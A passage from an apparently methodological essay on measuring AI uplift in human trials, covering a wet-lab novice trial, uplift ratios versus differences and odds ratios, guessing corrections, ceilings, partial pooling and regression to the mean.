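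The gain depends on the assumption that AI helps equally at every step. On the second core task, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind. A single *θ* above 1 summarises progress through that task, but it is not evidence that AI helped people finish.

Partial-progress outcomes also depend on how researchers code each step. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) used participants' notebooks to re-examine a planning step in the second core task. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who had requested materials, the original coding counted 56 as having made the right choice, but many of them had also requested wrong items. Only 29 used a workable plan in their final attempt, and 12 completed the task.

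On the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who planned correctly succeeded (21%), which makes practical skill look like the main obstacle. On the new coding, it was 12 of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper estimate, since those who planned badly might also have failed at the practical work. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they show where people failed but do not measure uplift. Measuring uplift would require coding the control arm in the same way.

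Comparing time to completion helps measure uplift only when enough people finish. Hong and colleagues compared the average time without success, counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period. For the first core task, the averages were 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without. For the full core sequence, they were 52.0 and 51.9 out of a possible 53 days, because nearly everyone in both arms failed.

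### Pooling the tasks in one model

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates their effects together and draws noisy ones towards the average. It includes a term for each participant's general skill. For the core sequence, the model gave an uplift ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task that the trial had not included, it gave 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio exceeds 1. (The 1.32 matches the ratio with two fewer control successes only by coincidence.)

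The estimate for the core sequence rose from 0.79 to 1.32 because the model also used data from tasks where the AI arm did better. This is reasonable if AI has similar effects on the five tasks. If AI helps with routine procedures but gives wrong answers on a task that needs careful analysis, an average over both kinds describes neither well. The estimate for a typical task also assumes that the new task belongs to the same family as these five. Five tasks provide little evidence of how much effects vary within the family, so the interval also depends on the model's prior.

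The researchers chose this model from four candidates by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results it was not fitted to. The chosen model scored −309.0, where values closer to zero are better. The same model without pooling across tasks scored −310.8, and the two models without individual skill terms scored about −363 and −365. These scores strongly support including individual skill but barely support pooling the effects of AI.

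The study's design also creates a problem that none of these models removes. Participants chose which tasks to attempt, some tasks opened later than others, and the third core task required success at the first. Someone counted as failing the third task might never have had the chance to try it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on individual tasks from the effects of these design features.

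The researchers designed the pooled analysis post hoc, after seeing that the planned analysis had too little power. Its interval reflects uncertainty within the model but not the freedom to choose a different model or set of tasks. The alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but all four used data from the same 153 people. The result supports a modest benefit as a plausible hypothesis for the next trial to test, but it does not replace the primary result. The 1.42 estimate should always be labeled "post hoc."

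### Two different claims about the same trial

"No significant uplift" means that the data do not rule out a ratio of 1. With so few successes, this would often happen even if AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (Because success was rare, these correspond to uplift ratios of about 1.9 and 2.6.)

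"No more than about 2.6 times" is a claim about which effects the data make unlikely. This is separate from whether the difference between the arms is significant, and a non-significant result can be compatible with a much larger effect. If three people had succeeded in the AI arm and one in the control arm, the result would still not have been significant, but the ratio would have been 2.96, with an upper limit of about 28.

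The upper limit is 2.62 in both the score interval for the primary outcome, which uses only the nine successes, and the pooled model's interval for a typical task. Active Site's public summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which matches the pooled model's interval for the core sequence. The score interval gives the limit with the fewest assumptions.

The upper limit matters because risk estimates depend on large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The results of the 2025 trial make a fivefold uplift unlikely for the models, participants and conditions tested.

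A repeat of the trial could, however, report "5 times" from very different amounts of evidence. With the same arm sizes, 25 successes against 5 would give a ratio of 4.9 and an interval from about 2.0 to 12. Five successes against one would give the same ratio but a wider interval, from about 0.6 to 41. Anyone who ties a decision to a ratio needs to specify how precisely a trial must measure it.

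### How hard the task should be

Researchers disagree about what baseline to aim for. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost no control can complete, because a task that most controls complete leaves little room for AI to help. Active Site found that differences were easier to detect on individual tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to 50%. The better baseline depends on what kind of effect the study needs to detect. The table gives the approximate number of people needed per arm for 90% power, using the same kind of test Hong and colleagues used for planning.

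| Success rate without AI | To detect a doubling | To detect a rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 95 |
| 6.6% | 350 | 170 |
| 18.8% | 96 | 310 |
| 40% | 24 | 420 |

(The normal approximation behind these figures is rough at 1%.)

A near-zero baseline makes it efficient to test whether AI raises novices' success rate to 11%, but very inefficient to test whether AI only doubles a tiny chance of success. Both effects may matter in a study of a catastrophic risk, since even a small chance of success is important when many people might try.

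Making the task easier raises the baseline but may change what the study measures. In the Los Alamos study, one of five controls and three of five AI users succeeded on the first attempt, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt and some expert help, the ratio was 1.33 or 2, depending on which of the paper's two control counts is right. The first-attempt ratio measures AI's benefit to someone with one chance, while the later ratio measures its benefit to someone who can try again with help.

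AI's effect on an easier part of a task also does not determine its effect on the whole task. If AI raised the chance of success by 25% at each of three successive stages, overall success would nearly double, because 1.25³ is 1.95. Bad advice from AI at one stage could cancel that gain. Measuring the stages separately helps find such obstacles, but only testing the full sequence shows whether people overcome all of them.

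Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a realistic task into segments that everyone attempts, even those who failed an earlier one. This keeps the randomised groups intact at each segment. In their trial, only one control reached the third day's work, so the comparison for that day was one person against three. They also argue that such studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people and conditions vary too much. That is sensible for a pilot with ten participants, but a description of ten people cannot put a useful upper limit on uplift.

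A better compromise is to keep the realistic end-to-end outcome, preregister strictly coded segments as additional outcomes, and run a pilot large enough to estimate the baseline. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots for this reason.

Their trial now provides some of that information. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, counts a measured baseline for novices among the trial's main contributions and proposes running such trials about every six months (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another AI model would cost comparatively little.

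Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, so new trials would be valuable. In November 2026 they still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Those studies will need their own control arms because the 2025 baseline is imprecise. It rests on 5 successes in 76, which gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. If 20% of people succeeded with a newer model, dividing by that baseline could give an uplift anywhere from 1.4-fold to 7-fold, even before allowing for error in the new result.

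## How the choice of scale changes the finding

Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 10% to 20% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Even in a study so large that sampling error is negligible, which group gained more depends on the measure.

| Measure | Novices (10% to 20%) | Experts (40% to 60%) | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Uplift difference | 10 points | 20 points | Experts |
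| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | Neither |
| Share of the gap closed | 11% | 33% | Experts |

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some studies in which AI was a "leveler" that helped weaker workers most, and others in which it was an "amplifier" that helped experts most. Differences in tasks and AI systems may explain much of this disagreement. But two papers could also use the numbers above to reach these opposite conclusions, without either making an error, if they measured uplift on different scales.

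The measures disagree because the two groups start at different levels. If both had started at 10%, whichever group ended higher would have gained more on all four measures. When the baselines differ, each measure implies a different idea of an equal gain. For experts who start at 40%, a gain equal to the novices' would mean reaching:

- 47%, to close the same share of the gap
- 50%, for the same difference
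- 60%, for the same odds ratio
- 80%, for the same ratio

An effect that is constant on one scale will usually vary on another. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes this as well known in epidemiology. So a claim such as "experts benefit more" is incomplete unless the researcher names the scale.

### Findings that hold on every scale

All four measures give the same direction of effect, so a finding that AI helped in one case and harmed in another does not depend on the scale. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites an example in which AI narrowed the gap between consultants on tasks within the model's ability, but made them less likely to reach correct answers on a task beyond it.

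When AI helps both groups, novices are most likely to show the larger improvement on the ratio, because a given gain is a larger multiple of a smaller baseline. They are least likely to show it on the share of the gap closed, because their gap is larger to begin with. If novices close a larger share of the gap than experts do, they also have the larger difference, ratio and odds ratio. If experts have the larger ratio, they also improve more on every other measure. The choice of scale therefore affects which group appears to benefit more only when novices have the larger ratio but experts close a larger share of the gap.

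If AI had brought both groups to 70%, for example, novices would have closed 67% of their gap and experts 50%, so AI would be a leveller on any scale. According to *Verified, not generated*, the studies that found levelling used AI that either supplied expertise weaker users lacked or produced reliably good output. Such an AI tends to bring everyone closer to its own level.

The same paper cites a study in which inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. If gains like these are percentages of each group's own sales, and experienced agents sell three times as much without AI, the inexperienced agents' gain in actual sales is nearly twice as large.

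### The case of the odds ratio

Only the odds ratio is equal for both groups in the example, and some statisticians have argued that effects are naturally steadier on this scale. It also never predicts an impossible success rate. Doubling a rate of 60% would give 120%, but an odds ratio of 2.25 raises it to 77%.

*On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes the claim that nature prefers the odds ratio, and attributes that impression to how people find it natural to set up their models. It also stresses collapsibility, meaning that the result for a whole population is an average of the results for its parts. The odds ratio lacks this property. If the study had equal numbers of novices and experts, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 40%. The difference of 15 points and the ratio of 1.6 each lie between the values for the two groups, but the overall odds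 ratio is 2.0, below the 2.25 in each group.

Two trials of the same AI can produce different odds ratios only because one had a more varied set of participants. Adjusting for skill can also change the odds ratio in a randomised trial, even when skill is perfectly balanced between the groups.

### Why a ratio needs a meaningful zero

In the running example, the control arm averages 25 points and the AI arm 60, a ratio of 2.4. If the graders gave everyone ten extra points for handing in their work, the averages would be 35 and 70 and the ratio would be 2.0. If the original scores already included ten such points and the graders removed them, the averages would be 15 and 50 and the ratio would be 3.3. Participants' abilities are the same in all three versions, and the uplift difference is always 35 points. The share of the gap closed also stays at 47%, as long as the maximum score shifts by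 the same ten points.

A ratio is meaningful only if zero means none of the thing being measured, as it does for completed tasks or minutes. A temperature of 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C does not mean no heat. Zero on a rubric means that someone earned none of the marks its designers chose to offer. Adding marks that everyone earns makes the ratio look more precise, because it raises the control mean without adding noise. If the control mean were about 25 marks, adding ten would lower the control group's coefficient of variation from 0.25 to 0.18.

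In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. They note that it has no units and that people without technical knowledge can understand it. They also claim that it stays comparable whether the underlying measure is accuracy, items processed per minute or a subjective quality score. This is reasonable for items per minute but wrong for most quality scores. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the experts' gain was 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If their control arm had averaged 2, the ratio would be 1.44. If the graders had numbered the same ten grades from 0 to 9, the ratio would be 1.88.

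### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice tests also have a misleading zero, because someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average. The usual correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly:

corrected score = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score).

Suppose AI raises the average score on a four-option test from 30% to 45%, a ratio of 1.5. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 6.7% and 26.7%, a ratio of 4. The correction also increases the difference from 15 to 20 percentage points, but the share of the gap to a perfect score that AI closes is 21% either way.

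Researchers have good reason to prefer the corrected ratio because it compares what people knew, excluding lucky guesses, but its denominator is much noisier. If the control mean of 30% has a standard error of 3 points, its CV is 0.10 before correction and 0.60 after, which is high enough that a 95% Fieller interval for the ratio would have no upper limit. The correction is also too small if people can rule out some of the options, because they then guess better than chance.

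### Ceilings

A maximum score limits how large a ratio can be. With a baseline of 25%, the ratio cannot exceed 4, and with a baseline of 80% it cannot exceed 1.25. A ratio of 1.2 therefore represents 80% of the possible improvement for people who start at 80%, but only about 2% for people who start at 10%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows the effect in real data. Participants did several tasks with an AI, which was 73% accurate on both of the tasks below.

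| Measure | Spotting fake hotel reviews (55% to 69%) | Classifying birds (81% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift difference | 14 points | 9 points |
| Uplift ratio | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of the gap closed | 31% | 47% |

AI helped more with hotel reviews than with birds when measured by the difference or the ratio, but more with birds when measured by the odds ratio or the share of the gap closed. The share of the gap closed is the proportion of errors that AI removed, which is probably what matters if each error does serious harm. Each review is either fake or genuine, so guessing scores 50%. After correction for guessing, people's score on the reviews rose from 10% to 38% with AI, a ratio of 3.8.

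Vaccaro and colleagues note that improvement usually gets harder near 100%, and suggest a non-linear scale that allows for this. One such scale is the odds ratio, on which a rise from 50% to 75% is about equal to a rise from 90% to 96%, because the odds roughly triple in both cases.

No formula can recover progress that a test fails to record. If experts already score full marks, AI might improve their work a great deal without changing their scores, and only a harder test would reveal it. A ceiling cannot make scores fall, however. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) compared stories by 38 children, written with and without AI and scored from 1 to 5. The weakest third gained 0.81 points on average, while scores in the strongest third fell. The strongest third averaged about 3.8 without AI, so they had room to improve, and the paper concludes that the decline was not simply a ceiling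 effect. (Noise in the scores used to rank the children may explain part of the pattern.)

The share of the gap closed is noisy when the control mean is close to the maximum, just as the ratio is noisy when the control mean is close to zero. Its denominator is the distance from the control mean to the maximum, which is 75 points in the running example. With a standard error of 6.3 points, that distance has a CV of only 0.08, and the estimated share of 47% has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 62%. If the control arm averaged 90 with the same standard error, the distance would be 10 points and its CV would be 0.63.

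### One study, several rankings

Zhang and colleagues published their study of novices in February 2026. It used eight sets of test questions and tasks, known as benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Format | Tasks | People per task | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Long multi-step task | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short answer | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
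| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all that apply | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose all that apply | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all that apply | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choose one or short answer | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |

The ten participants from non-STEM fields worked through the six written and multiple-choice benchmarks over two months, alternating between AI and no AI. The 47 with STEM backgrounds knew how to program, and each typically did one of the long tasks, either with or without AI throughout. People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. People working without AI had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Everyone recorded a best guess and a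 confidence rating every 30 minutes.

Average scores were higher with AI on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably left less for AI to add. The next table shows results where the paper's text gives both averages.

| Benchmark or task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Share of the gap closed |
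|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 24% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 34% |
| One of the three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 73% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 | −11% |

Of the two multiple-choice tests, the Virology Capabilities Test showed the larger AI uplift by ratio, but the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test did by difference. The coding task ranks first by difference and second by ratio. The paper mixes the two scales when it describes the roughly fourfold increase on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as the most extreme case, although the increase on the Virology Capabilities Test was more than fivefold.

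Scale AI, which ran the study with partners, writes in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The five-hour coding task does have the largest difference in the table. But the largest ratio comes from a test with a 90-minute limit, and the longest task showed no benefit.

The Virology Capabilities Test's higher ratio also depends on very few correct answers. If "two people per task" means one with AI and one without, its control score of 5.1% represents about three correct answers out of 60. One more correct answer in the control group would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to about 4.2, nearly the same as the other test's.

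Guessing adds further uncertainty. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test list 4 to 10 statements, and people must pick out all the correct ones. Blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. If its success rate averaged 2% across the test, correcting for guessing would raise the ratio from 5.4 to 8.3.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

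The paper labels the interval around 4.16 as an odds ratio interval but doesn't label 4.16 itself. The adjusted accuracy rates confirm that it is an odds ratio too. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the paper reports. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16-fold, it would have reached 21%.

Readers can convert an odds ratio into an uplift ratio if they know the control success rate *c*:

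uplift ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* × odds ratio).

With *c* fixed at 5%, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The uplift ratio of about 3.4 corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points. The mislabelling exaggerates the benefit, but the study still found a large one.

The same mistake would matter much more on an easier test. An odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to an uplift ratio of 2.3 when the baseline is 25%, 1.6 when it is 50% and 1.2 when it is 80%.

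### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standardised difference divides the gain by the standard deviation of scores instead of their average, so the scale's arbitrary zero doesn't affect it. Free marks and guessing corrections leave it unchanged. But the standard deviation is noisy too, and it depends on the participants and the test as well as the AI.

With ten people per arm and normally distributed scores, a measured standard deviation of 20 is compatible with a true value from about 15 to 30. Even if the 35-point gain were exact, the standardised difference could then be anything from 1.2 to 2.3. As with a ratio, noise in the denominator makes the average result too high. Hedges' *g* is a standardised difference that corrects for this bias, which reduces the 1.75 in the running example to 1.68. Noise in the standard deviation accounts for about 30% of the standardised difference's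 variance here, and it hardly matters for smaller effects. By comparison, noise in the control mean accounts for 85% of the log ratio's variance.

It is harder to deal with differences in which sources of variation the standard deviation includes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly before generative AI was common. People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Changing the baseline therefore reversed the sign of the result, whose size also depends on the scale.

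For each experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues averaged each participant's scores over all trials and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. The number of images per person ranged from as few as 15 in some experiments to as many as 500 in others. Luck affects a person's average more on a short test, which widens the spread and shrinks the standardised difference, *g*. Suppose that people's true accuracy is 70% on average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that AI adds 5 points. Then *g* would be about 0.35 with 15 images and 0.61 with 500, although the AI helps equally in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this variation. They also note that samples of doctors, students and online workers are not fully comparable.

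AI can change the spread as well as the average. If it reduced the AI arm's standard deviation in the running example from 20 to 10, the standardised difference would be 1.75 using the control arm's spread, 2.2 using both arms' and 3.5 using the AI arm's. The control arm's spread is easier to defend, because the AI has not affected it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The *g* was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) compared with people alone. Among the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI alone, it was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. The difference between 0.64 and 0.53 does not show that newer AI helps people less, because the two analyses cover different people,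 tests and tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that standardising does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions.

### Choosing a scale

The uplift difference is the best measure for predicting how many more people will succeed. In the opening example, giving AI to 1,000 novices would produce 100 extra successes, and giving it to 1,000 experts would produce 200. If 10,000 novices and 1,000 experts attempted the task, there would be 1,000 extra successes among the novices and 200 among the experts. A risk assessment therefore also requires an estimate of how many people might try, which none of the measures provides.

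A ratio is more useful than a difference when AI helps with one stage of a longer process. If the stages are independent and AI doubles the chance of passing one without affecting the others, it doubles the chance of finishing. The ratio should then be the same for people who are better or worse at the other stages, while the difference would change.

The share of the gap closed suits an AI that helps by correcting answers people would have got wrong. If it supplied the right answer to a third of the questions each person would have missed, novices would rise from 10% to 40% and experts from 40% to 60%. The ratio of the assisted score to the baseline would be 4 for novices and 1.5 for experts, but both groups would have closed a third of the gap to a perfect score.

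Odds ratios are useful inside a statistical model because they cannot produce success rates above 100%, but it is better to convert the results back into success rates for readers. Standardised differences are hard to avoid in a meta-analysis of studies with unrelated scoring systems, but a single study can report its result in the original units.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers cannot combine findings from studies that use different outcome measures and methods of analysis. Agreeing to report ratios would not solve this, because a score of zero would still mean something different on each rubric. Researchers can help more by publishing both arms' average scores and standard deviations, along with the maximum score and the score expected from guessing. Readers can calculate all of these measures of uplift from those figures.

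## Apparent differences in uplift between people and between tasks

A study may find that AI tripled the success rate on one task and did nothing on another, or that weak participants gained more than strong ones. Such patterns can appear on every measurement scale and still be due to chance. The uplift for a single task or subgroup is estimated from only part of the data, so it varies more by chance than the overall result does.

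### How much variety noise can produce

Suppose a study has ten tasks, each with 15 attempts without AI and 15 with it. On every task AI raises the true success rate from 20% to 40%, so the true uplift ratio is always 2. The sampling variance of each task's log ratio is

0.6 ÷ (15 × 0.4) + 0.8 ÷ (15 × 0.2) ≈ 0.37,

which gives a standard error of 0.61. About 95% of the observed ratios should therefore fall between 0.6 and 6.6. One success among the controls and six with AI would give a ratio of 6, while five and four would give 0.8, and neither result would be surprising. The table shows how often a study of ten identical tasks would contain something that looks worth explaining.

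| Result | Chance in a ten-task study |
|---|---|
| At least one task has no control successes, so its ratio is undefined | 30% |
| At least one task has a ratio of 5 or more | 69% |
| On at least one task, the AI arm does worse than the control arm | 55% |

If the study were repeated, the first and last of these tasks would again both have an expected ratio of about 2, even though a researcher could easily think of reasons why AI was so useful on the first and harmful on the last. Tasks or people chosen for extreme noisy scores tend to score closer to average when researchers measure them again, which is called regression to the mean.

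### Subtracting the sampling variance

Real differences between tasks and sampling error both spread out the observed results, and their variances add:

variance of observed log ratios ≈ variance of true log ratios + average sampling variance.

If the ten observed log ratios had a variance of 0.49, subtracting 0.37 would leave 0.12 for the true differences, a standard deviation of about 0.35. The true ratios would then lie mostly between 1 and 4, although the observed ones would spread from about 0.5 to 8.

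But ten tasks give a poor estimate of a variance. Even if all ten had the same true ratio, the observed variance would fall between about 0.11 and 0.78 in 95% of studies, so 0.49 is no evidence that the true ratios differ. If the observed variance is below 0.37, the subtraction gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero.

When some tasks have more precise results than others, a related calculation works better. It squares the difference between each task's log ratio and the weighted average, divides by that task's sampling variance, and adds up the results. If the true ratio is the same for every task, the total is on average one less than the number of tasks.

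In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the uplift ratios for the five individual tasks ranged from 0.85 to 1.58. The sum of their squared deviations from the average, each scaled by its standard error, is about 2.9, compared with about 4 expected from noise alone. The ratios are therefore, if anything, more alike than expected if the tasks had identical effects. However, this calculation treats the tasks as independent. The same people attempted all five, so chance differences between the groups would have moved several ratios in the same direction.

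AI may still have helped more on some tasks than on others. Five imprecise ratios could hide large differences, and the participants' chat transcripts suggest that there were some. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for the first core task but often gave wrong recommendations on the second. The transcripts are better evidence of a real difference between the two tasks than the tasks' ratios of 1.25 and 0.85.

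### Partial pooling

Once researchers have estimated the true variance, they can use it to improve the estimate for each task. Partial pooling combines a task's own result with the average over all tasks:

pooled log ratio = *w* × (task's log ratio) + (1 − *w*) × (average log ratio),

where *w* is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the sampling variance. With 0.12 and 0.37, *w* is about 0.25, so each task keeps a quarter of its distance from the average. The next table shows the result for two tasks when the average ratio is 2.

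| Observed ratio | If true ratios do not vary | If true log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.35 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The estimates depend heavily on the true variance, which is hard to measure with only ten tasks. A Bayesian model handles this by averaging over the plausible values instead of choosing one, but with few tasks the results depend a good deal on its prior.

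Partial pooling also assumes that researchers have no advance reason to expect more uplift on some tasks than on others. If they have such a reason, they can include task type in the model, so that each task's estimate moves towards the average for its type. The usual formula assumes that true effects are roughly normally distributed, so it pulls the estimate for a real outlier towards the average along with estimates that are extreme by chance.

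When researchers calculate each task's sampling variance from its own counts, precision weighting gives more weight to tasks where the controls were lucky, so the average comes out too low. For example, a task with one control success and five AI successes has a ratio of 5 and an estimated variance of 1.07, while one with five control successes and four AI successes has a ratio of 0.8 and an estimated variance of 0.32. Models that work directly with the numbers of successes and failures, such as the pooled model in Hong and colleagues' trial, avoid this bias and can include tasks with no control successes.

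### Why people who start low seem to gain more

Noise also creates a negative correlation between people's starting scores and their gains. Someone who has a bad day on the first test gets a low starting score and will probably improve on the second test whatever happens in between. The gain is the second score minus the first, so an error that lowers the first score also raises the gain.

If the two tests have equal standard deviations *s* and a correlation of *r*, the covariance between the first score and the gain is *rs*² − *s*² = −(1 − *r*)*s*². The gain has a standard deviation of *s*√[2(1 − *r*)]. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

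correlation between baseline and gain = −√[(1 − *r*) ÷ 2].

This correlation is −0.5 when *r* is 0.5, and still −0.22 when *r* is 0.9. When the two scores are unrelated, it is −0.71. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) also derive this last value in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. They note that many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported a strong link of this kind, which led researchers to conclude that the drugs worked best for patients with very high pressure, but the link disappeared under a suitable analysis.

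Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, use the repeatability *R*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If true gain is unrelated to true starting ability, the expected slope of measured gain against starting score is *R* − 1. For blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 13.6 between people and 9.1 within the same person, *R* is about 0.69 and the slope is about −0.31. A patient whose first reading is 10 units higher will appear to gain 3.1 units less on average, even if the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

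A randomised control arm reveals the artefact. Suppose everyone in an uplift trial takes a first test without AI, the scores have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, and *r* is 0.5. AI then adds exactly 35 points to the second score of everyone in the AI arm, and practice adds nothing. The researchers split each arm at the median of the first test.

| Half on the first test | First score | Second score, control arm | Second score, AI arm | AI arm's gain from first test | Difference between arms |
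|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9 | 17 | 52 | 43 | 35 |
| Upper | 41 | 33 | 68 | 27 | 35 |

In the AI arm, the weaker half gained 16 points more than the stronger half. The gap looks much larger when the gains are expressed as a percentage of the first score (478% against 66%). But in the control arm, the weaker half improved by 8 points and the stronger half fell by 8, so comparing the arms within each half gives the correct uplift of 35 points for both.

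Noise in the first test still puts some able people in the lower half and some weak ones in the upper half. If AI really did help weak participants more, the comparison between arms would therefore understate the difference, but the noise would not create a difference where none exists.

The same artefact affects tasks, and there a control arm does not remove it, because the control arm's score is itself the baseline. In the ten-task example, every task has the same true control rate and the same true uplift. Yet the expected correlation between observed control rate and observed uplift difference is about −0.63, because each control rate appears on both sides of the comparison. A plot of these tasks would seem to show that AI helps most where people do worst without it. Researchers can avoid this by ranking tasks with separate data, such as a pilot study, or by using half of the controls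 to measure difficulty and the other half to calculate uplift. (With 15 attempts per arm, the halves would be very noisy.)

### Corrections when there is no control arm

In 1962 P. D. Oldham proposed relating the gain to the average of the first and second scores instead of to the first score alone. Positive luck on the first test lowers the gain and raises the average, while positive luck on the second raises both, so equal amounts of noise cancel. The covariance between the gain and the average works out as

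(variance of second scores − variance of first scores) ÷ 2.

Oldham's method therefore amounts to asking whether scores became more or less spread out. If AI helps weaker people more, the spread should shrink.

Chiolero and colleagues object that Oldham's method relates the gain to people's level halfway through rather than at the start. They simulated the growth of 500 children whose body mass index at age 5 had a known link with later change, and in most scenarios the method did not recover that link. The spread can also grow without any link, because people respond differently. Fontanari and Santos add that the spread can stay the same even when the link is large. A real tendency for low starters to gain more shrinks the spread, varied individual responses widen it, and the two effects can offset each other.

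*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, on a proposed rule about how patients recover, partly defends Oldham's method. It points out that Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the two variances are equal, and that this often guards against false findings. That seems right for a clear fall in spread, which is hard to explain by equal noise on both tests, but an unchanged spread is weak evidence either way.

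Another correction, which Blomqvist published in 1977, removes the noise from the slope directly:

corrected slope = (observed slope + *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*),

where *k* is the share of the variance in first scores that is measurement error. If *k* is 0.5 and the observed slope is −0.5, the corrected slope is 0. The method was accurate in Chiolero and colleagues' simulations when they supplied the right value of *k*. Fontanari and Santos find it less attractive in smaller samples. With 100 people, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one, and with fewer than 50 it sometimes produced extreme values. They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and testing whether it differs from *R* − 1 instead of from zero.

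Both approaches need an estimate of measurement error, which two scores per person cannot provide. An uplift study with several scores per person in each condition can instead estimate how strongly baseline and change would correlate from noise alone. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026) did this for people's movements under low and high mental load. It pooled each participant's measurements from both conditions, split them at random into two fake conditions, and recalculated the correlation, repeating this many times.

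The simplest protection is to give people two early tests, using one to rank them and the other to calculate their gains, so that the same luck doesn't affect both. Chiolero and colleagues caution that noise in the ranking test still pulls the estimated link between rank and gain towards zero.

### Percentage gains and other shared denominators

Dividing the gain by the baseline score does not remove the artefact. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, shows that if the percentage change is truly unrelated to the baseline, the expected correlation between them is still √[(1 − *r*) ÷ 2] in size.

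In one of Tu's examples, dentists treated 47 gum lesions and measured how deep each was before and after. Deeper lesions seemed to improve by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.354 that differed significantly from zero. But the before and after measurements had a correlation of only 0.207, so the expected value was 0.63 if there was no link between initial depth and percentage improvement. The observed correlation was significantly below 0.63, so changing the null hypothesis reversed the conclusion and suggested that deeper lesions improved by a smaller percentage. However, measurement error makes Tu's own test produce too many false positives.

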